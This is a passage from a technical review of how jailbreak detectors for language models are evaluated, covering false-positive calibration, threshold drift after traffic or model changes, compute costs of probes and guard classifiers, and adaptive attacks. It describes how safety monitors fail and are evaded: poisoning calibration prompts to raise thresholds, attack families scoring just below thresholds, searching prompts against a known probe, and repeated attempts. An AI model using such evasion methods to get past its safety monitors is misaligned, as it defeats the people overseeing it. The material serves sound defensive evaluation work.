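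The calibration prompts must not come from any detector's training data. A probe tends to give low scores to the benign prompts it was trained on, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new prompts. Tied scores can also make a target FPR unreachable. If a detector that rates prompts from 0 to 100 gives 3% of benign prompts the top rating, it can flag all of them or none, so no threshold produces an FPR of 1%. Flagging only scores strictly above the threshold keeps the FPR from exceeding the target, but catches fewer attacks.

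### False alarms when attacks are rare

The right budget depends on how rare attacks are. If a share π of all prompts are attacks, the precision, or share of flagged prompts that really are attacks, is

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

The table applies this to 1,000,000 prompts that include 1,000 attacks. The two operating points are realistic, since the linear probe tested by Tehabsim and colleagues caught an average of 70.5% of attacks on Llama-2 at a 5% false-positive budget, and 41.6% on Llama-3 at a 1% budget.

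| | 5% FPR, 70% TPR | 1% FPR, 41.6% TPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks caught | 700 | 416 |
| Attacks missed | 300 | 584 |
| Benign prompts flagged | 49,950 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 1.4% | 4.0% |

The stricter threshold misses 284 more attacks but avoids 39,960 false alarms, or about 141 for each additional miss. An operator who blocks every flagged prompt would probably prefer it, while one who just sends flagged prompts to a second check might accept the looser threshold. Even at the stricter threshold, 24 out of 25 flags are wrong. For half the flags to be right at a TPR of 41.6%, the FPR would have to be about 0.04%, or one benign prompt in 2,400.

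Computer security researchers have long known about this problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in a 2000 paper that a useful network intrusion detector needs a very low FPR as well as a high TPR. Erbacher (2022) revisits that paper in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and says that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still have FPRs of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions at 1 in 1,000.

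*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) distinguishes two mistakes that researchers make with such figures: choosing a measure that ignores the need for a low FPR, and interpreting a suitable measure as though attacks and benign prompts were equally common.

### Why a high AUROC can go with a low TPR

AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0% to 100%. The FPRs that matter to an operator, up to about 1%, have only about a hundredth of the weight in that average.

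A detector that gives 1% of benign prompts higher scores than any attack, but ranks every attack above the remaining 99%, has an AUROC of 0.99. Yet it catches no attacks at any FPR below 1%. Another detector might score half of the attacks above every benign prompt and be unable to distinguish the other half from benign prompts. Its AUROC is only 0.75, but it would be far more useful to most operators because it catches half of the attacks with no false positives.

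### How many calibration prompts are enough

If a threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate on 200 calibration prompts, only two of those prompts score at or above it, so a slightly different sample could change the threshold a lot.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give a formula for the size of this effect. For n calibration prompts, they calculate

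ℓ = ⌊(n + 1) · α⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down, and in effect use the ℓ-th highest score as the threshold. If there are no ties and new benign prompts come from the same source as the calibration set, the detector's true FPR follows a known distribution:

FPR ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

With n = 200 and α = 1%, ℓ is 2 and the average FPR over possible calibration sets is 2/201, just under 1%. But about one set in eleven would give a true FPR above 2%. The next table shows the range that contains the true FPR for 95% of calibration sets.

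| Calibration prompts | 1% budget | 5% budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.1% to 2.8% | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% to 1.3% | 4.4% to 5.6% |

Bates and colleagues point out that with 1,600 calibration prompts and a 1% false-positive budget, an FPR above 1.5% is still quite possible. By their formula, the probability is about 3%. The relative error is roughly proportional to 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration prompts and α is the budget, so a 1% budget needs five times as many prompts as a 5% budget for the same relative precision.

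*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) checked the formula on images. It made 53 separate calibration sets of 10,000 images each and estimated the true rate for each threshold from the more than 520,000 remaining images. The spread of the 53 rates closely matched the prediction.

An operator who needs more certainty that the FPR will stay within 1% can raise the threshold. With 1,000 calibration prompts, setting it at the sixth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest reduces the chance of exceeding a 1% FPR from about 46% to 7%. With only 200 prompts, even setting it at the highest score leaves a 13% chance.

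#### Intervals for the results

The measured rates also have sampling error. If a detector flags 5 of 500 benign prompts in the test, its realized FPR is 1%, but the exact 95% binomial interval runs from 0.3% to 2.3%. If it catches 14 of the 19 prompts in a small attack family, the interval for its TPR runs from 49% to 91%.

A bootstrap can combine the errors from the calibration prompts and the attack prompts:

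1. Draw a new calibration set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and recalculate the threshold.
2. Draw a new set of attack prompts in the same way and calculate the TPR at that threshold.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the TPRs.

If many prompts share a request, the program should draw all the prompts for that request together, because near-copies add little independent evidence. To compare two detectors, it should use the same draws for both and calculate an interval for the difference in TPR, because two separate intervals can overlap even when one detector is reliably better.

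### Thresholds on real traffic

The formula of Bates and colleagues assumes that calibration prompts resemble the prompts the detector will receive. To test what happens when the two differ, Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated five detectors on 200 curated instructions from Dolly, with a 5% limit on the FPR, and then measured the FPR on 500 real user prompts from ToxicChat.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
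| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

Sampling error could explain FPRs up to about 9%, but most of the measured rates are higher. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the allowed FPR. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with Dolly, so the source of the calibration prompts mattered more than their number.

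MTK and the probe also used Dolly prompts as benign examples, which partly explains their results, because other Dolly prompts then got low scores and the threshold was set low. Windowed perplexity has no such examples, so this can't explain its result. Real users evidently also write stranger prompts than a curated collection contains.

Tehabsim and colleagues then recalibrated the detectors on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought the FPRs closer to 5%, but detection dropped sharply. The probe's average TPR fell from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. Two papers that calibrated on different prompts could therefore test the same probe on the same attacks, both claim a 5% FPR, and report TPRs that differ by about 25 percentage points on Llama-2 or 36 on Vicuna.

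The same applies to the published results for MTK. Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, calibrated on 200 Dolly prompts in one experiment and reported that MTK caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues found that it caught 92.9% with a Dolly threshold but 42.9% with the ToxicChat threshold. Their test had only 42 attack prompts, but a drop from 39 caught to 18 is too large to dismiss.

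Similar failures occur outside jailbreak detection. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested guardrails that compare the text of AI agents' replies. The thresholds produced no false alarms on 192 calibration replies for either model, Luna or Sol. On 192 harmless replies with new request templates and source formats, the guardrail flagged 7.8% for Luna and 35.9% for Sol. If the true FPR were 7.8%, 192 independent trials would almost never produce zero alarms, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

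*SpecGuard* (2026) found a milder version of the problem in a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The detector's normal range of scores differed between mathematics, programming, conversation and summarization. Even on summarization, the hardest case, the score separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.874. The paper recommends recalibrating on representative traffic rather than training a new detector for every dataset. The results of Tehabsim and colleagues support this advice but also show that recalibration can greatly reduce detection.

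### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can also stop giving the intended FPR when the model changes, even if the traffic stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds for a 1% FPR, then updated the underlying language model without changing the probe or threshold. In the worst of 18 tests, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the tests where the FPR at least doubled or halved, the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058.

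For example, suppose benign scores follow a bell curve and the update raises every score, for benign and harmful prompts alike, by 1.3 standard deviations. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same. But the threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the benign average and is now only 1.03 above it, which gives an FPR of about 15%.

The false-positive rate (FPR) at least doubled in eight of nine tests in the first part of the study. In the second part, it doubled in two of nine and fell by at least half in one. The two parts used different kinds of updates and different input formats, so it isn't clear why the results differ. Resetting the threshold on stored benign prompts brought the FPR back to its target in all nine tests of the first part and required no new labels.

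Stored prompts are a security risk, however. At a 1% false-positive budget, a set of 1,000 prompts allows ten scores at or above the threshold. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those prompts account for all ten, and the threshold rises to the level of their scores. When Shire and Kim did this, the probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Operators therefore need to control who can add to the calibration set.

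### Attack families just below the threshold

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on ToxicChat and evaluated each attack family separately. For MTK, they found seven cases with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% at a 5% false-positive rate. The last column shows the TPR expected from the AUROC if benign and attack scores were normally distributed with equal variance.

| Model | Attack family | AUROC | Measured TPR | Expected TPR |
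| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% | 72% |
| Llama-2 | Zulu | 0.902 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% | 63% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 0.925 | 10.8% | 65% |
| Mistral | DrAttack | 0.928 | 12.4% | 66% |
| Vicuna | SAA | 0.850 | 2.6% | 43% |
| Vicuna | Zulu | 0.866 | 10.8% | 47% |

In these cases, the attacks score higher than most benign prompts but lower than the few that set the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK flagged Zulu attacks less often than ordinary user prompts.

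A small change in the false-positive rate can greatly change the detection rate. MTK caught 11.4% of SAA attacks on Llama-2 at a realized FPR of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. With 500 benign prompts and 500 attacks, it would have caught 443 more attacks with 11 more false alarms. SAA prompts differ mainly in their suffixes, so their scores probably lie close together, and a small change in the threshold moves it past nearly all of them.

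The uncertainty in the FPR is about as large as that change. A detector that flags 27 of 500 benign prompts has a measured FPR of 5.4%, with a 95% interval of 3.6% to 7.8%. Reporting a single TPR here, whether 11% or 100%, would be misleading. Reporting the TPR at slightly lower and higher thresholds would show the jump. But MTK's failure on SAA was stable on Llama-3.

Other detectors had similar gaps. Of the 16 model-detector pairs in which the detector uses the model's internals, 11 had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. Nine pairs still had such a family when SAA was excluded, and in eight of those nine, Zulu was one of them.

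Other low TPRs occur because the detector barely separates attacks from benign prompts. On Llama-3, for example, the linear probe's AUROC on SAA was only 0.586. A looser threshold could make MTK effective on Llama-2, but not this probe. Reporting AUROC alongside the TPRs helps distinguish the two cases.

### When the order of two detectors reverses

MTK and windowed perplexity change places on Llama-2 depending on the measure. The table gives averages over the twelve families.

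| Measure | MTK | Windowed perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.935 | 0.574 |
| TPR at a 5% budget | 57.0% | 25.2% |
| TPR at a 1% budget | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| TPR at a 1% budget, without SAA | 13.6% | 9.6% |

Windowed perplexity has an AUROC barely better than chance, while MTK's is excellent. But at a target false-positive rate of 1%, the perplexity filter catches more attacks on average and raises fewer false alarms, flagging 3 of the 500 benign prompts compared with MTK's 7.

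Most of the perplexity filter's advantage over MTK comes from SAA. The filter caught every SAA prompt and MTK caught none, and each family counts for a twelfth of the average. Without SAA, MTK is ahead again. Since the SAA prompts all make the same request, which detector ranks higher depends on that request.

Tehabsim and colleagues warn against treating their results as a ranking because they had to adapt some of the detectors. The reversal between MTK and the perplexity filter is another reason for caution, since neither of those was adapted. A service that mostly receives copied suffixes would benefit more from the filter, while one that mostly receives rewritten requests would benefit more from MTK. An average that weights all twelve families equally doesn't reflect the mix of attacks that either service receives.

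### Reference prompts and random seeds

At each layer, MTK ranks its 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half harmful, by their distance from the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign ones. If the ten nearest prompts overall are all benign, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. Each harmful prompt that is closer than the tenth benign one raises the average. An algorithm called an isolation forest then flags prompts whose averages across all the layers look unusual for a benign prompt.

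Changing the reference prompts therefore changes the scores. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that did not appear in the test. They recalibrated each time and averaged the results over three sets of reference prompts. The table shows MTK's TPR at a 5% false-positive budget.

| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other families, before | Other families, after |
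| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

Replacing the same 200 prompts with ordinary harmful requests left detection of SAA below 1% on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, so the style of the new prompts caused the improvement. But with the new prompts, MTK became worse at detecting the other eleven families on every model, and on Mistral it also became worse at detecting SAA. Tuning the reference prompts on one family and reporting only that family would make the detector look much better than it is.

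Even a few bad entries in the reference set can affect a detector's AUROC. Three of the harmful reference prompts for Llama-2 were formatting errors, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Over 50 random draws, MTK's AUROC on SAA tended to rise with the number of these errors in the reference set (rank correlation 0.83).

The random seed determines which reference prompts MTK uses, which attack prompts are tested and how the isolation forest is built. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK with seeds 0 to 49, plus the published seed where it fell outside that range. The average AUROC changed little, but on Mistral the TPR on SAA ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%. The range was the same when only the reference prompts changed. In every run, MTK caught less than 20% of the prompts in at least one attack family with 50 or more prompts.

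The published seed had the highest average AUROC on three of the models and the second highest on Llama-2. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why the developers chose these seeds. The published results are close to the best that MTK achieved, so a typical user should expect somewhat lower scores. A fair comparison uses several seeds, with the same number for every detector, and reports the median and range. A perplexity filter has no random parts, so its results vary only with the choice of prompts.

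Tehabsim and colleagues also caution that changing the reference prompts didn't consistently cause more variation than sampling different test prompts. ToxicChat and WildChat are only substitutes for a particular service's traffic, and an automated system assigned WildChat's benign labels. The bootstrap intervals apply to the twelve attack families tested, not to new ones, and the attackers didn't try to evade the detectors. The four chat models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may be quite different on current models.

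### A results table for a fair comparison

The table below is a template for one detector on one model. Each detector in the comparison needs its own copy, filled in using the same prompts. The calibration prompts should come from the intended service or the closest available substitute. "Interval" means a 95% interval.

| Row | Sample to state | AUROC | At a 1% budget | At a 5% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
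| Threshold | Source and number of calibration prompts | – | Score | Score |
| Ordinary traffic outside the calibration set | Source and number of prompts | – | Realized FPR, interval | Realized FPR, interval |
| Harmless prompts that look harmful | Source and number of prompts | – | FPR, interval | FPR, interval |
| Each attack family, in a separate row | Number of prompts and distinct requests | Value, interval | TPR, interval | TPR, interval |
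| Average over families | Number of families | Mean | Mean TPR, with and without the best family | Mean TPR, with and without the best family |
| Thresholds at half and twice the budget | Same attack prompts | – | TPR for each family | TPR for each family |
| Repeated runs | Number of seeds and what they change | Median and range | Median and range of TPR for each family | Median and range of TPR for each family |

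## Matching cost, access and training data

A detector that needs only the text of the prompt can have the same false-positive rate as one that needs the model's weights and thousands of labelled jailbreaks. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* that evaluations of guardrails, their term for detectors and other defences added around a model, often overlook what the guardrails cost to run.

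### What each detector consumes

Wang and colleagues measure a guardrail's extra delay, which is the average response time with the guardrail minus the time without it, and its memory overhead, which is the increase in peak GPU memory. Neither measures total computation. Ten runs of a model in parallel on ten processors take about as long as one run but use ten times the computation, so a comparison needs to report delay, memory and total computation.

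The delay also depends on the prompts. Some guardrails that check the prompt had a negative delay on attacks, because the model doesn't generate a reply when a prompt is blocked. Most traffic is benign, so the delay on harmless prompts that pass the check is more useful to an operator.

The next table combines three sources. The times come from *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) and cover 100 harmless questions on everyday physics, including Llama-3.1-8B's replies. The percentages compare a detector's computation with the protected model's and come from an Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The remarks on measured memory come from Wang and colleagues.

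| Detector | Extra runs per prompt | Delay and memory | Labelled attacks | Access | Measured cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windowed perplexity | None with the protected model as scorer, otherwise one run of the scorer | Little delay; memory for a separate scorer | None | Log-probabilities of the prompt's tokens, or text with a separate scorer | 18 seconds |
| First-token detector | None, or one if an added instruction must not affect the reply | Wait for one reply token, or five for SPD | None for a refusal score; needed for SPD | Log-probabilities of the first reply tokens | – |
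| Linear probe | None | Negligible | Jailbreaks or plain harmful requests | Hidden states | About 0.1% (illustrative) |
| Guard model | One, or two if it also checks the reply | Can run in parallel; about 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at 16-bit precision | Used in its original training | Text | 0.6% to 25%, depending on size |
| SmoothLLM | Ten | Wait for complete replies; no extra memory measured | None | Text | 407 seconds |
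| GradSafe | One forward and one backward pass | Memory for gradients | Reference prompts | Weights and gradients | More memory than several guard models |

GradSafe requires a lot of computation because it needs a backward pass, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward pass. It pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and calculates gradients, which show how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then compares these gradients with stored ones from unsafe prompts.

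Implementation can greatly change how much memory a baseline needs. Wang and colleagues ran their perplexity filter on a separate 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, so it used about as much extra memory as Llama Guard, a guard model of the same size. The filter would have needed far less memory with GPT-2.

Combining the measurements into one score hides such details. Wang and colleagues averaged five measures: two of missed attacks, plus delay, memory use and false-positive rate. They first rescaled each measure so that the best guardrail got 1 and the worst got 0. Prompt Guard, a small classifier, ranked first although it missed 60% of the attacks. The prompt-checking version of GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it decides, had the lowest attack success rate but ranked last. The rescaling also makes each score depend on which other guardrails are tested, since adding a very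 slow one would push all the others' delay scores close to 1. Reporting each measure in its own column avoids both problems.

### When a signal is free

A signal from the protected model takes almost no extra computation if the model would process exactly the same prompt anyway. If the detector adds an instruction, the extra computation depends on where the instruction goes. Attention only uses earlier tokens, so an instruction before the prompt changes the hidden states of every prompt token. If the instruction must not influence the reply, the model has to process the whole prompt a second time. An instruction after the prompt leaves the earlier computation intact, so the model only has to process the instruction itself. With a 2,000-token prompt and a 100-token instruction, putting the instruction first adds 2,100 tokens of processing, while putting it last adds 100.

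FJD's signal is therefore free only if the replies remain usable with its instruction in place. Otherwise, a comparison should count a second run.

A perplexity filter that uses the protected model also adds some computation. It needs a probability for every token of the prompt, so it requires logits at every position, whereas a chat service needs them only at the last one. In Llama-2-7B, the matrix that produces the logits has 131 million of the model's 6.7 billion parameters, so calculating them at every position adds about 2% to the computation for processing the prompt, which is comparable to running a very small guard model.

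Someone without access to the protected model's hidden states can train a probe on an open model and give that model the same text. The probe is still tiny, but the open model has to process every prompt just for the detector, so detection takes as much compute as running a guard model.

### Anthropic's study of reused computation

The separate guard models in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the cost of running the protected model, which gave Anthropic a reason to look for cheaper detectors. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then tested whether detectors that reuse the protected model's own computation could do as well.

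All the detectors were trained on the same kind of data, about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The detectors saw only the prompt. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions in various disguises, some of which did not appear in training, and 2,500 prompts written by people who had attacked other Claude models. The harmless test prompts included OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, so false-positive rates on ordinary traffic would probably be lower.

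The main measure was an AUROC with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, so performance at low false-positive rates has far more influence than it does on an ordinary AUROC.

The standalone classifiers used for comparison need 0.6%, 2%, 9% and 25% as much compute as the protected model. The table shows where the detectors that need less compute ranked among them. Most of the compute figures for those detectors are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the protected model's architecture confidential.

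| Detector | Approximate cost | Performance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | Similar to the 25% classifier |

The first two probes have the same weights and differ only in how they combine the scores of individual tokens. The second one updates a running score at each token t:

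EMA_t = 0.5 · s_t + 0.5 · EMA_{t−1}

Here s_t is the probe's score for the token, between 0 and 1, and the final score is the highest value that EMA_t reaches. Three consecutive tokens with a score of 1 after a run of zeros raise the final score to 0.875. In a 1,000-token prompt, the same three tokens raise a plain average by only 0.003. A long harmless passage can therefore dilute the score of a short harmful one under a plain average, but not under the highest EMA_t.

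Anthropic made the retrained layer by copying the model's last layer and training the copy to classify prompts, leaving the layers below unchanged. According to the study's summary, it outperforms the classifier that uses a quarter as much computation as the model, but according to the results section, the two perform similarly. The retrained layer needs about a sixth of the classifier's computation.

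The comparison may slightly understate how well standalone classifiers can perform. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained the underlying small models on amounts of text proportional to their size, and acknowledge that much longer training would improve them. Nobody attacked any of the detectors directly, so the ranking might change against an attacker who did.

### Cheap first, expensive second

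An operator can also run a cheap detector on all traffic and send only suspicious prompts to an expensive one. The average cost per prompt is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second. Harmful prompts are too rare to affect the average much.

In the 2025 study, using a moving-average probe or a retrained layer as the first stage reduced computation more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection. Some combinations did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone, probably because the two stages made different mistakes and the first removed prompts that the second would have wrongly flagged.

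The second stage receives only the inputs that the first stage escalates, so if the first stage escalates 90% of attacks, the pair can catch at most 90%. A paper that proposes a probe as a first stage should therefore report the probe's true-positive rate at the escalation threshold, where the false-positive rate may be 5% or 10%, as well as the result for the whole system.

#### Anthropic's production system

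*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems at Anthropic. In the first, a small language model checked every conversation and sent about 10% to a model three times its size. If running the larger model on every conversation takes 1 unit of compute, this system takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The second system replaced the small model with a linear probe on the protected model and sent on about 5.5% of traffic. The probe uses almost no compute, so the total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the first system's. The reported reduction was also about eightfold.

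In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, a probe on every layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token.

The next table compares four systems. "Serious jailbreaks" are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

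| System | Computation relative to the older system | Refusals on real traffic | Serious jailbreaks found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One large classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small model, then large model | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then large model | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

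If the older system added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as reported in 2025, the version with the probe would add less than 1%. The refusal and escalation figures come from a month of tests on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. About one in 110 of the conversations that the probe escalated ended in a refusal, so blocking every conversation it escalated would have stopped about 110 times as many.

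Cunningham, Wei and colleagues emphasize that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the original 2025 system to 0.05%. But in their table, the older system refused only 0.073%, and two of the newer systems refused less than the version with the probe. The probe's clearest benefit was therefore that it needed little compute. The evidence for better protection is weaker, because at the older system's rate of serious jailbreaks, 198,000 attempts would still produce at most one serious jailbreak about 12% of the time.

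This probe is also more elaborate than a standard baseline. It reads every layer, scores the reply as the model writes it, and averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. Anthropic found that using fewer layers made it worse. Its success is good evidence for probes in general but doesn't show how well a one-layer probe on the prompt would work in the same system.

#### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

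In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They trained most probes only on short prompts and short conversations, none of which used the disguises found in their set of known jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attacks missed, with the false-positive rate on short, harmless coding prompts in the last column.

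| Detector | Long prompts | Known jailbreaks | Conversations | False positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 70.5% | 63.3% | 1.05% |
| Probe with attention over short windows | 3.0% | 2.4% | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 8.7% | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack inside a very long prompt, for the same reason that whole-prompt perplexity misses a suffix in a long prompt. Beating this probe would therefore be weak evidence for a new detector. A linear baseline for long prompts needs a moving average or a maximum over windows, with a threshold that accounts for the extra false alarms. A moving-average version in the same study missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts.

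Training on long prompts also helped, reducing one attention probe's miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Training cost needs a separate entry because a detector's running cost doesn't include it.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, using Flash only when the probe's score was intermediate. This combination had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty is large enough that most of the settings they tried could be equally good.

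### Trained and untrained detectors

Goren and colleagues' detector, AlignTree, shows how training data can decide the outcome of a comparison. It passes signals from the hidden states to a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote. Its training and test sets both included PAIR and AutoDAN attacks, though they shared no prompts. The perplexity filter and SmoothLLM were not trained on attacks. The table gives attack success rates on a small Qwen model.

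| Defence | PAIR | AutoDAN | PromptInject | MalwareGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 51% | 48% | 50% | 91% |
| Perplexity filter | 50% | 47% | 50% | 84% |
| SmoothLLM | 49% | 44% | 43% | 77% |
| AlignTree | 6% | 0% | 41% | 4% |

AlignTree beat SmoothLLM by more than 40 percentage points on the two families it had trained on. Its training data didn't include PromptInject, a set of prompts that tell the model to ignore its instructions, and there its lead was only two points. It did very well on MalwareGen, a set of requests for malicious code that also wasn't in the training data. This may be because AlignTree had also trained on several collections of plain harmful requests.

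Goren and colleagues state which families overlap, and their result is useful to an operator who already has examples of current attacks. But we can't tell from it whether AlignTree's signals are better than perplexity or whether any classifier trained on the same examples would have done as well. Comparing AlignTree with a linear probe trained on the same prompts would have helped.

One fair design gives every method the same data. Trained detectors learn from the same jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and benign prompts. Methods that need no training can use the same examples to choose their settings, such as the window length of a perplexity filter or the number of prompt copies in SmoothLLM. This design suits a paper that claims to have found a better signal, and the 2025 Anthropic study comes close to it.

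The other design puts trained and untrained methods in separate tables, with the same test prompts and false-positive rate in both. This design suits a paper whose detector is meant to work without examples of jailbreaks. The table for trained methods needs separate columns for attack families that were in the training data and families that weren't. Detectors trained only on plain harmful requests can go in the untrained table if the table includes a note about their training data.

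MTK's harmful reference prompts and the worked examples in SelfGrader's instructions count as training data, though they are easy to overlook. Training data is harder to match for an off-the-shelf guard model, because its developers may have trained it on the attack families in the test. Researchers can retrain the model on the shared data for the first design, or report it in a separate row with whatever its developers disclose about its training data.

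Each method should also get the same amount of tuning. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. Compared with a typical seed, this reduced test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, while the best type of probe beat the averaged linear probe by 3.9 points. The gain from extra seeds is small, but it could decide a close comparison if only the new method received them.

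## Testing against attackers who know the detector, and testing detectors together

Most published detection rates come from tests on jailbreak prompts that predate the detector. A real attacker can change a prompt once the detector flags it, and testing with adaptive attacks measures how much protection remains when that happens.

### Why old attacks favour new detectors

People who design a detector can usually check it against the standard attack collections as they choose its layer, features and training data, and they drop designs that miss a well-known family of attacks. The collected attacks are older than the detector, so none of them was designed to evade it. Perplexity filters lost this advantage when Jain and colleagues, and later Boreiko and colleagues, built attacks that took the filters into account. If a paper cites those results against perplexity filters but tests its own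 detector only on old prompts, the comparison is unfair because only the filters have faced attacks designed to get past them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks fully or substantially broke 12 well-known defences.

Old attacks also stop working on newer models. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, a role-play template called DAN got harmful answers from Vicuna on 95% of requests, from GPT-4o on 0% and from Claude Sonnet 4 on 1%. With the same number of attempts, the undisguised requests succeeded 7% of the time on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. A detector that flags every DAN prompt would have a TPR of 100% on that family but prevent almost no harm on either newer model.

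### The same attacker for every detector

An attacker who has a probe's weights can check each candidate prompt against the probe before sending it. If the same attacker has to guess how a new detector works, the new detector will look stronger than the probe even if its signal is no better. Chen and colleagues suggested keeping their first-token method secret. An operator may well want to do that, but could keep a linear probe secret too. The fairest comparison tests every detector, including the baselines, against both attackers who know how it works and attackers who don't.

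The search budget should be counted in candidate prompts rather than hours, because an attacker can try fewer candidates per hour against a slow detector. The search on the unprotected model should have the same budget. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each search against a safeguard from the final prompts of their search on the unprotected model, so the later searches had a head start. On Llama-2, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests with no safeguard and on 50% with a defence that votes over altered copies of the prompt. Most of the increase came from better prompts rather than from the defence. When they ran the 100 prompts from the search against the defence on both systems, the success rates were 42% without the defence and 53% with it.

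#### Counting attempts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first attack's rate was based on the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second's on one reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

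Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama-2-7B 50 times each, with settings that made the replies very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the gap is only approximate, but repeated attempts may explain much of the success credited to clever attacks.

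*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* shows the same effect. The table gives the share of 100 plain harmful requests that succeeded at least once.

| Attempts per request | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 58% | 46% | 5% |
| 15 | 83% | 56% | 5% |
| 36 | 94% | 63% | 6% |
| 80 | 98% | 67% | 9% |

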